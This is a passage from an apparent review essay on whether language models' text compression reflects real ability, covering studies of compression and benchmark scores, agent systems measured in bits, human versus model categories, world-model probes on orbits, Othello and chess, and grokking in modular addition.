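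For code, the straight-line relationship between compression and test scores seems to be part of a curve. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding comparison with newer models specialised in code. They suspected that the scores were unreliable, because some models lost points for badly formatted answers and others had seen test-like material in training. They therefore gave every model a little extra training on the same 4,995 examples and tested it on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. Bits per character then correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score.

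With a logarithm, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If one saving raises a model's score from 20% to 40%, the next saving of the same size raises it to 80%. One would expect this if the last few bits depend most on knowledge of the subject, as with the murder mystery.

### Size as a common cause

Larger models trained on more text have both lower losses and higher scores, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation lowered the loss by 0.1 bits per character and added 15 points to the average score. The models would then lie exactly on a straight line, whether the extra points came from better compression, from more facts stored in more weights, or from something else that changes with scale. The main analysis by Huang and colleagues doesn't separate these possibilities.

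To do that, researchers have to vary size and loss separately, as Zhengxiao Du and colleagues did in 2024 with models that shared an architecture, a way of dividing text into tokens and a body of training text. Models of different sizes that had reached the same loss got about the same scores, which suggests that size helps only by lowering the loss. This doesn't show that compression produces the ability. Almost anything a model learns about its texts will lower the loss, so the loss may simply be a good summary of how much the model has learned.

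Finzi and colleagues' chess models are also a counterexample, since those with higher loss later became better at evaluating positions. A lower code length therefore does not always make one model more able than another.

The correlation leaves out L(M), the length of the model, which is a bigger difficulty for step 1. The texts in all three areas total about a third of a gigabyte, while the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2 take up 14 and 140 gigabytes. If the weights counted, the ranking would depend almost entirely on model size, and the models with the best scores would mostly be the worst compressors.

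Huang and colleagues reply, correctly, that the size of the weights becomes negligible if the model compresses enough text. But if the larger Llama saved 0.1 bits per character, it would have to compress about ten trillion characters to offset its extra 126 gigabytes. Storing each weight separately is wasteful, so the real number may be much lower. The correlation is good evidence that accurate predictors do well on tests, but it is no evidence that small, coherent models do.

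A sceptic could fully accept the correlation. Benchmarks measure capability, and a system would get better at both predicting text and answering questions as it accumulated useful correlations.

### After training for reasoning

After pretraining, companies now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how this stage depends on pretraining. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of the solution right.

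For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the loss from the first stage predicted the final puzzle scores well. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. The relation between compression and ability therefore seems to still hold after reinforcement learning, at least in small models that all get the same amount of it.

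The loss is a poorer guide to models' scores when they practise on puzzles for different amounts of time. Two models that compress chess games equally well can end up with very different scores if one practises for longer. As total computation grew, the best share to use for practice also rose, from 5% to 32% for models with 20 million parameters.

Reinforcement learning helps partly by making the models more reliable. After it, the larger models solved many more puzzles on the first attempt, but hardly any more when they had 16 attempts. On easy puzzles, it mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already tended to make. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before, though it also strengthened some wrong moves. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than compression, reports a related pattern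 in mathematics, where models that solved more problems within several attempts before reinforcement learning also solved more after it.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for measuring ability by text compression. Huang and colleagues excluded tuned models because they no longer predict arbitrary text. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a model's scores sharply while its compression of ordinary text stays the same or gets worse.

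### Counting bits for whole agent systems

Many models now work as agents, which search for documents, run programs and check their own results. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extend the measurement to the whole system. They count the bits that someone would have to send for the system to reconstruct a target, such as the answer to a question. The question, the model and the tools are not counted, because both sender and receiver already have them. A tool's value is the average number of bits by which it reduces the count.

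If only one output is acceptable, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If many outputs are acceptable, the sender can run the system with different random seeds (numbers that fix its random choices) until one produces an acceptable output, then send the number of that seed. With 32 seeds, this takes 5 bits. The sender uses one more bit to indicate which method was used. If no seed works, the sender falls back on arithmetic coding.

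In five small experiments, the components reduced the number of bits as follows:

| Component | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that reverses text, for text written backwards | 2.88 bits per byte | 0.74 |
| List of legal moves in chess | 9.83 bits per move | 6.55 |
| Related protein as a template for filling in a hidden sequence | 200.7 bits per protein | 116.8 |
| Feedback from a checker on newly designed proteins | 403.0 bits per protein | 27.6 |
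| Relevant documents for a question | 24.5 bits per answer | 6.2 |

Irrelevant documents reduced the answers only to 21.5 bits, and on 24 of the 100 questions they made the answer harder to predict.

Measuring in bits can reveal progress that success rates hide. If a tool raises the chance of solving a problem from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10), the system still almost always fails, but the tool has saved 90 bits. The experiment with newly designed proteins demonstrates this advantage less well. A success took about 6 bits, so the averages imply that each failure took more than 1,000. Most of the saving came from a rise in the success rate from 68% to 98%, which an ordinary test would also have shown.

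The measure also depends on how much computation the system may use. In another experiment, the system stored short stories as summaries and regenerated from each a story that another model accepted as having the same content. The system needed 292 bits per story with one attempt at each summary and 128 bits with 64 attempts. Qin and Zhang conclude that a system's ability to compress is a curve over computing budgets, not a single number.

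The paper presents the experiments as exploratory and warns against applying the figures to deployed systems. A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't count the information in the tools. A system with a search tool that already contained every answer would need almost no bits, and so would count as extremely intelligent. Leaving the weights out of a language model's code length causes the same problem, but it is worse for agents because the uncounted part can include the whole internet.

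### Writing the shortest program

Some tests avoid this by asking a model to write the entire description. In the *KoLMogorov Test* (2025), by Ori Yoran and colleagues, a model is given a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. For the even numbers from 2 to 200, one solution is the Python program `print(*range(2,201,2))`, which has 22 characters, while the sequence has 346, including commas. A program that contains the whole sequence is correct but no shorter than the sequence, so this test is closer to step 1 than a next-token loss is.

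Yoran and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on recordings, text, DNA and sequences they had generated with random programs, and both models did poorly on all four. Models they trained specially for the task did much better on the generated sequences, but that skill carried over poorly to the natural data. Models have become far better at programming since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

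A model's failure on the natural data is also hard to interpret. Most of the information in a recording is fine detail that no short program can reproduce, so even the best possible program might be only slightly shorter than the output of a good file compressor. Most people couldn't write a short program for a stretch of DNA either.

*SuperARC*, a test by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, likewise asks models to find what generated a sequence and to predict how it continues. On short binary sequences, the language models did worse than the researchers' own method, which combines symbolic search with statistics. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' progress comes from memorising more data. However, their method relies on a precomputed table of the outputs of a huge number of tiny programs, and such a table covers short binary sequences. The comparison shows that exhaustive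 search works very well on tiny problems, as Achille and Soatto's account of search would predict, but it doesn't show which approach is better at finding short descriptions of anything larger.

### What models discard

A finished model can't keep every correlation in its training text, and researchers have begun to measure what it drops. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked at the internal representations that models form as they read. They estimated how much information a representation holds about the text so far (X) and about the text that follows (Y). Writing Z for the representation and I for shared information, they score a model by the ratio

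I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

If a representation holds 4 bits about the past and 3 about the future, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the model has kept only what helps it predict.

Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo 2 7B through its training, using saved copies that its developers had published. At first its representations gained information of both kinds. Later they slowly lost information about the past that didn't help with prediction, and the ratio moved towards 1. Across six families of models, those with a higher ratio did better on six benchmarks.

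This counts against the claim in step 4 that models only accumulate correlations. But a model improves its ratio by dropping what doesn't help it predict, so it can score well while keeping a predictive correlation that a simpler rule could replace. Most of the estimates also consider only single tokens, because longer stretches of text rarely recur often enough to count, so they provide little evidence about whether a model has found deeper structure. Size may explain part of the correlation with benchmarks here too, because models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had trouble compressing late in training.

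### Human categories and model categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) compares people directly with more than 40 language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It uses 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychological studies of the 1970s. Those studies recorded each item's category, such as "bird" or "furniture", and how typical of that category people judged it to be. For example, a robin is a typical bird, while a bat hardly counts as one.

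A model represents each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a position in space. Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group words whose embeddings lie close together, then compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at the layer where each agreed best. At the input layer, where a word's embedding doesn't yet depend on its context, most scores were below 0.2.

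Larger models did no better than smaller ones in English. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, matched or beat many far larger models. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are even older and learn from little more than which words occur near each other, came close to the best layers of modern models. So simple correlations are enough to recover much of the boundary between birds and furniture, and this level of agreement doesn't show that a model has learned more than those correlations.

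The models did worse on typicality. If a model's representations were like people's, its embedding of "bird" should be closer to "robin" than to "penguin". The correlations between this closeness and people's typicality ratings were mostly below 0.2. Word2Vec's correlations were between 0.35 and 0.44, higher than those of almost all the newer models.

Shani and colleagues also examined 57 saved copies of an earlier OLMo model, from 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens into its training. Agreement with human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly. The layer with the best agreement moved from near the output towards the middle. Their other measures of the model's internal structure also showed fast change followed by slow reorganisation, which broadly resembles the two phases that Conklin and colleagues describe.

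### A score for compression and meaning

To compare how efficiently people and models group things, Shani and colleagues defined a score for any way of sorting items X into groups C:

score = I(X;C) + β × distortion

Lower is better. The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that an item's group label gives about which item it is:

I(X;C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| log₂|C_c|

Here |X| is the number of items and |C_c| is the number in group c. Sorting 552 words into ten equal groups has a complexity of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and putting them all into one group has a complexity of zero. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between a word's embedding and the centre of its group. Distortion is high when all the words are in one group and zero when each word has its own group. The number β sets the balance between the two terms, and the main comparison uses β =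 1.

The models' groups scored better than the human categories on all three datasets. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these preserve nuance and are more useful for reasoning and communication. Their criticism that models keep too little detail is the opposite of the sceptic's in step 4, which is that models keep too many correlations. If their conclusion is right, step 3 is also doubtful, because people would compress less than the models.

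Among 13 models, the compression score had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). Gemma 2 9B had the worst compression score and the best exam result. With so few models, though, a moderately strong correlation could easily go undetected.

### How the human score is calculated

The comparison is seriously flawed because it favors the k-means groups over human categories. Both scores use distances between the model's embeddings, and k-means chooses its groups to make those distances small within each group. Human categories were not fitted to the embeddings in this way.

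Suppose that a model places four animals along a line, with "penguin" at 0, "seal" at 1, "robin" at 10 and "dog" at 11, perhaps because penguins and seals appear together in texts about Antarctica, and robins and dogs in texts about gardens. People sort the four into birds and mammals. Each animal is then 5 away from its group's average position, so the distortion, which is the average squared distance, is 25. The k-means method pairs the penguin with the seal and the robin with the dog, for a distortion of 0.25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, which is added to the distortion to give a score. The human categories score 26 and the model's groups score 1.25, where lower is better, although a biologist would want the human grouping.

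Categories from almost any outside source would have higher distortion than the same number of k-means groups. The human score uses only one thing from people, the list of which word belongs in which category. It doesn't measure how people represent birds or furniture, so it can't show how much people compress. It does show that human categories differ from the clusters in a model's embeddings, but the agreement of 0.55 had already shown that. If researchers built the space from people's own judgements of similarity, groups fitted to that space would also have lower distortion than the human categories.

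The complexity term is also flawed, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. If 543 of the 552 words are in one group and the other nine have a group each, complexity drops from 3.3 bits to 0.17, although the grouping is useless. The balance between the terms also depends on the scale of the embeddings, because doubling every number in them quadruples the distortion without changing the complexity.

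### Colour names as near-optimal compression

A study of colour words by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) avoids the main flaw, because it measures human categories in a space based on human perception. It used the names that speakers of English and of 110 languages from non-industrial societies had given to 330 coloured chips. Some languages have only three or four basic colour terms, and others have eleven or more. The researchers asked how well each vocabulary balances complexity against accuracy. Complexity is the amount of information its words carry about the colour a speaker has in mind, and accuracy is how closely a listener can reconstruct that colour.

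For any level of complexity, there is a theoretical limit on accuracy. The languages came close to this limit, and most were more efficient than hypothetical versions with all their categories shifted around the colour wheel. Languages differed mostly in how they balanced complexity against accuracy, with more words allowing greater accuracy. The best possible systems also have soft boundaries, as real ones do. A vague border between blue and green can therefore be part of an efficient code, whereas Shani and colleagues treat the untidiness of people's categories as inefficient.

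In 2020 the same group reported that names for artefacts and animals also reflect efficient coding. So the evidence that human categories are inefficient is weak, and there is good evidence that they are efficient in at least one domain. The evidence for efficiency only partly supports step 3, because a vocabulary develops over many generations of speakers and each child learns it ready-made.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, ran a similar test on language models. They taught a model a made-up system of colour names from examples, had it name further colours, and used its answers as examples for the next round. Starting from random names, the models moved towards more efficient systems, as people do in such experiments. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of efficient systems found among people. The other leading models settled on very simple ones,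 so on this fairer measure they erred towards too much compression.

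## Tests of whether models trained on sequences find the law behind them

Researchers know the rules of a board game or a simulated solar system, so they can train a network on sequences from one and check whether it has a world model (an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data) or has only learned patterns in the data. They can't check a language model trained on English as directly, because nobody can write down the rules that generate English text. These tests bear on step 4 of the sceptical argument.

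### The inductive bias probe

When a learner has only a few examples of a new task, many answers fit them, so its predictions depend on its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it tends to adopt. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test for a world model. If a network has learned the states of a world, its predictions on a new task should depend on those states.

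Their simplest world is a "lattice", a row of up to five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put (S), without leaving the row. The state is the walker's position, so the walks RRL and RS lead to the same state, position 2. The probe has five steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next step in a large number of random walks.
2. Invent a task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1. All walks that end at the same position then have the same label.
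3. Show a copy of the network 100 labelled walks and train it briefly to predict the labels.
4. Record the labels it predicts for other walks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.

One score measures how consistently the network gives the same label to walks that end at the same position. The other measures how often it gives different labels to walks that end at different positions. Both are needed because a network that labeled every walk 0 would get a perfect score on the first. On each score, 1 is perfect and 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative one.

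Planets have continuous positions and speeds, so two planets are almost never in exactly the same state. For continuous states like these, Vafa and colleagues compare the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that has access to the true state. If the network has the right inductive bias, its answers for two inputs should be about as similar to each other as the oracle's are.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

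For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would go next. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets don't move.

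Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about gravity, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the network had found Newton's laws. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the sun and planets. The researchers gave the network 100 small tasks in which the answer was a simple function of this state. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

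They then trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law says is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its forces for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out which law its answers followed. The program found a different formula in each of five samples:

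| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. Three of them leave out distance, so they imply that the sun would pull just as hard on a planet twice as far away. The search itself works, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to the answers of a simple method with access to the true state.

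The experiment shows that the network's answers followed no simple law of gravity. It doesn't establish Vafa and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples are answers from the same network to questions from the same test set. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 can only give values between 0.54 and 1 (times a constant), while true forces in the simulated systems can differ by a factor of many thousands. A search program is likely to return formulas like these when nothing simple fits, and which one it returns may depend on which points are in the sample.

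### The same test on general-purpose models

This network was trained only on orbits. The training data of general-purpose language models includes physics textbooks, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three of them: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with a number for 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the other 440 numbers. The numbers were the strengths of the gravitational force, but the researchers didn't tell the models this.

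Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force times the squared distance is always the same. In the paper's printed example, the force at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.0000290767. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and the product is 0.0212. Another known position also gives 0.0212, so anyone who noticed this could fill in all the missing forces.

The models mostly did poorly on the five solar systems. Symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from their answers, although it found simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network. Any of the models could have stated the law, but they failed to recognise that it applied. People who have learned a formula for an exam often make the same mistake. The test was small, and AI companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones.

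### Othello and the lattice

In the lattice world, the networks' scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. The best network, an LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier item.

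Othello is a harder test. Two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board, and each move turns over lines of the opponent's tiles between two of the player's own. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. An identical transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on the games gave the network no useful information about the board and made it worse at telling boards apart.

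Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. Consistent with this, the transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the networks' boards often had wrong tiles but the right set of legal moves.

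Such a grouping can't be all that the networks represent about the board. Two boards that allow the same moves now will usually allow different ones a few turns later, so a network that treated them as identical would soon predict illegal moves. The networks did use more than this grouping in another test in the same paper, where they had to predict from the moves which colour had more tiles on the board. The transformer was right 96% of the time if it had first trained on Othello games and 75% if it hadn't. Training on games also helped every other type of network on this task and on two others that depended on the board.

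These results also cast doubt on the probe. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on the three tasks, but they give the correlations without signs. Recalculating them from the published tables, with accuracy as the measure of performance, gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better probe scores did worse, although the last figure depends heavily on a single untrained network. The probe may measure what a network does after 100 examples, but here it was a poor guide to how well the network could use what it knew about the board. The failure on gravity is more convincing because the force predictions show it without relying on the probe scores.

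### Why the network missed Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of three design choices, and that changing them lets an ordinary transformer represent Newton's forces.

The first was how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and made every interval a separate token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so the list for interval 3,500 is at first no more likely to resemble the list for interval 3,501 than the list for interval 12. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are next to each other.

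The orbit network only partly learned this. Liu and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of each token's numbers that best matched its true coordinate, and the best match had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. When they used these sums to plot a circular orbit, it appeared as four blurry clouds. With such a distorted map, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

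Experiments with a simpler kind of data, points on a sine wave, showed how the map depends on the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 intervals, the gains from more data slowed well before the map was accurate, and making the network's lists of numbers longer didn't help. Cutting the number to 128 helped a great deal, though intervals that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

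The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves, so that it doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors building up. To predict a whole orbit, the network has to treat its own predictions as past positions, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Tokens limit this problem because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

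To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle small errors in them. With the right amount of noise, networks that used coordinates beat networks that used tokens at every training set size. But the coordinate networks still didn't represent the force accurately.

### Two points or a hundred

The third choice was how much of the past the network could see. Newton's laws need very little of it. If the time step is short, then approximately

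next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the sun. The acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, so earlier positions than the last two add no information.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks that could see different numbers of past positions. They then searched each network's internal activity for weighted sums that matched the force, or that matched the size, shape and direction of the orbit's ellipse. The best matches had these values of R²:

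| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given 100 past positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to them and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. It couldn't fit an ellipse reliably to only two positions and represented the force instead.

Restricting networks to the recent past produced the Newtonian model but also increased their prediction errors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If each past position is wrong by about 0.1, then twice the current position minus the previous one, as in the formula above, is wrong by about 0.22 (0.1 × √(4 + 1)), and later steps build on that error. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

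This counts against the idea that the best predictor is the one that has found the deepest law. Selecting the network with the lowest prediction error would have meant rejecting the one with the clearest representation of force. Training for prediction rewards whatever predicts best under the training conditions, and with noisy data that can be a summary of a long history instead of the mechanism behind it.

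This supports the sceptic less than it may seem to, because an ellipse is more than a collection of correlations. A few numbers describe it, and it is exactly right for a single planet around a sun. The simulations contained none of the moons, comets or falling objects that make Newton's laws a better compression than Kepler's, so representing forces would have done little to improve compression. A stronger test would train a network on many kinds of motion at once, then check whether it represents forces even when given the whole history.

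The result fits step 2 of the argument in one way, since the network represented the law precisely only after it had lost most of the correlations. But the researchers, not the network, decided what to ignore. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

The two positions were also enough only because every simulated sun had the same mass. In the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, one sun could be ten times as heavy as another, so the same two positions could lead to different next positions. A network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the sun pulls, so it couldn't discard as much of the history.

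Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism can handle situations completely unlike the training data. That is plausible, but they don't test it with an experiment. The inductive bias probe was meant to measure whether a network can apply the force to a new task, and finding the force in the network's internal activity doesn't prove that it can. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals only implicit knowledge and that researchers have to know what to look for.

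### Othello-GPT and the heuristics dispute

The dispute about world models had begun earlier, with a small network called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on the moves of random legal games without showing it a board, and reported in 2023 that its internal activity represented the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a simpler way to read the board, using a weighted sum of that activity to tell whether a square was empty, belonged to the player about to move, or belonged to the opponent. Earlier attempts with weighted sums had failed because they classified tiles as black or white.

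To test whether the network uses the board that can be read from its activity, researchers changed the activity until the reading showed a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This was good evidence that prediction alone can produce an internal model that affects what a network does.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research report, describes an attempt to find out how the network works out the state of the board. One rule found inside the network was roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". The rule sometimes fires when B4 or C4 doesn't belong to the opponent, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Some neurons responded mainly to the number of moves so far, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal moves early in a game.

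The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT combines many such rules, each of which applies to a small part of the board and is often but not always right. They couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. Relying on imperfect rules would explain why the network, despite having 25 million parameters, still predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 times, which a short program for Othello would never do.

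Readers of the report objected that a compact algorithm can look like a bag of rules when a machine runs it in parallel. For example, a program might check each square in turn for a legal move. If a network does all the checks at once, using separate neurons for each, an observer sees many separate local tests, even though one short instruction could generate them all.

This objection works for the second half of Othello-GPT's computation, finding the legal moves once it has computed the board state. A move is legal if a straight line of the opponent's tiles runs from the square being played to one of the player's own tiles. There are 1,036 such lines, and the researchers found neurons in the middle layers that detected three-quarters of them almost perfectly. All 1,036 follow from one rule, so this part of the network may have a very short description even though it is large.

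The objection is weaker for the first half, where the network reconstructs the board from the moves. The rule about A4 is sometimes wrong, so it can't be one copy of the exact rule for turning over tiles. But approximate rules may be close to the best that a network like Othello-GPT can do, as they were for the cellular-automaton models with limited computation. The obvious method, updating the board after every move, can take 60 steps in a row, and the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it worked out for the previous move, because that result appears only in its later layers, and the earlier layers can't use it.

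The internal board and the heuristics are compatible. Othello-GPT represents the state of the game and uses it, but works out that state with inelegant heuristics. Other networks have learned something closer to an algorithm. In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela internally represents good moves further ahead, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

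### Keeping track of a chess position

Chess is a similar test with more complicated rules and a huge supply of human games. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2022) showed that transformers trained only on lists of moves can learn to track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy. The models did much worse when they couldn't attend to the whole game. This is the opposite of what happened with the planets, because the last two moves of a chess game don't determine the position, which can include a rook that hasn't moved for 30 turns.

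A network could predict human chess games accurately because they are familiar, since people often play the same openings. To separate familiarity from knowledge of the rules, Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on 10 million human games and tested them on both human games and games of random legal moves. After every move, a network had to give the exact contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it was, which castling moves were still possible and a few other details, and a single error made the whole answer wrong.

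On human games, most of the improvement from making the networks larger came before about 18 million parameters. On random games of the same length, the types of network still differed at about 40 million parameters, the largest size tested. A test using only human games would therefore have overestimated how well some networks had learned the rules.

In the two smaller sizes, three types of recurrent network did far better than the transformer. Recurrent networks can't access earlier moves directly, so they have to update a running summary with each move, and that summary has to describe the position. The transformer was also the weakest at the lattice task. In these experiments, compressing the past into a summary seems to help a network learn to track a state, provided that the summary can hold everything that matters.

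These were small networks trained for a single task. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, but they have trouble playing it. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 of them and found that only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when the models could request a list of legal moves. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758, a beginner's level. Results also varied widely with the wording and format of the prompts.

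More recent models play better but still make illegal moves. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating on *ChessBench* (2026), 1,149, which is roughly the level of a casual player. The benchmark's "coherence" score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 scored 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. At most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games therefore contained an illegal move, and at most 23.6% of Claude Fable 5's.

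*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post about these results, concludes that the models have no adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that listing the legal moves in the prompt raised a Claude Opus model's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This improvement shows that working out which moves are legal was a large part of the problem. But more than a quarter of the moves were still illegal, and losing track of the pieces can't explain those errors, because the model only had to copy a move from the list.

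The coherence scores also make the models' tracking look worse than it is, because one illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. If a model makes 40 moves per game and its mistakes are independent, a score of 0.915 corresponds to about one illegal move in 450, and a score of 0.764 to about one in 150. Most chess games soon reach a position that has never occurred before, so a model can't be that reliable by repeating memorised games and must be using some information about where the pieces are.

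An illegal move is only indirect evidence about whether a model tracks the position, since the model may track every piece correctly and still misapply a rule. In a more direct test, the model writes out the position after a list of moves. *ChessQA* (2025) lists one such test, PGN2FEN, among benchmarks that mostly measure a single aspect of chess.

Choosing good moves is a separate skill from tracking the pieces. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the single best move when given the full position in writing, so they don't have to reconstruct it from earlier moves. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced human players solved between 40% and 75% of the samples they tried. A low chess rating can therefore reflect weak planning as well as poor tracking, so it doesn't measure whether a model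 knows where the pieces are.

Models that track the board with approximate rules, as Othello-GPT seems to, would make errors like these. They would nearly always give a legal move but occasionally an absurd one. A system that had extracted the exact rules of chess, and could apply them reliably, would never make an illegal move.

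## What models memorise, and what happens when it is removed

Othello-GPT seems to have ended training with a large collection of imperfect rules. Some other small networks start by storing answers one by one and end with an exact rule, and researchers have watched the stored answers disappear. If large language models did the same, step 4 of the sceptical argument would be wrong, because training itself would remove the stored answers.

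### From stored answers to a rule

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that a network can get all its training examples right, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly solve those too. This is called "grokking". Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside the network.

The task was addition modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums. A small transformer trained on 30% of them over thousands of passes. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, it got nearly all of the rest right too.

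The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock with 113 hours, and adds the angles. Going past the top of the clock takes care of starting again from 0. The network does this at several frequencies k, where the hand moves k hours for each unit. It then gives every possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all the other frequencies from the network's output, its predictions improved.

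They could therefore follow the general method separately from the stored answers. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only stored answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it developed the rotation method, but its loss on new sums stayed about the same. It lost the stored answers between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and only then did it suddenly do well on new sums.

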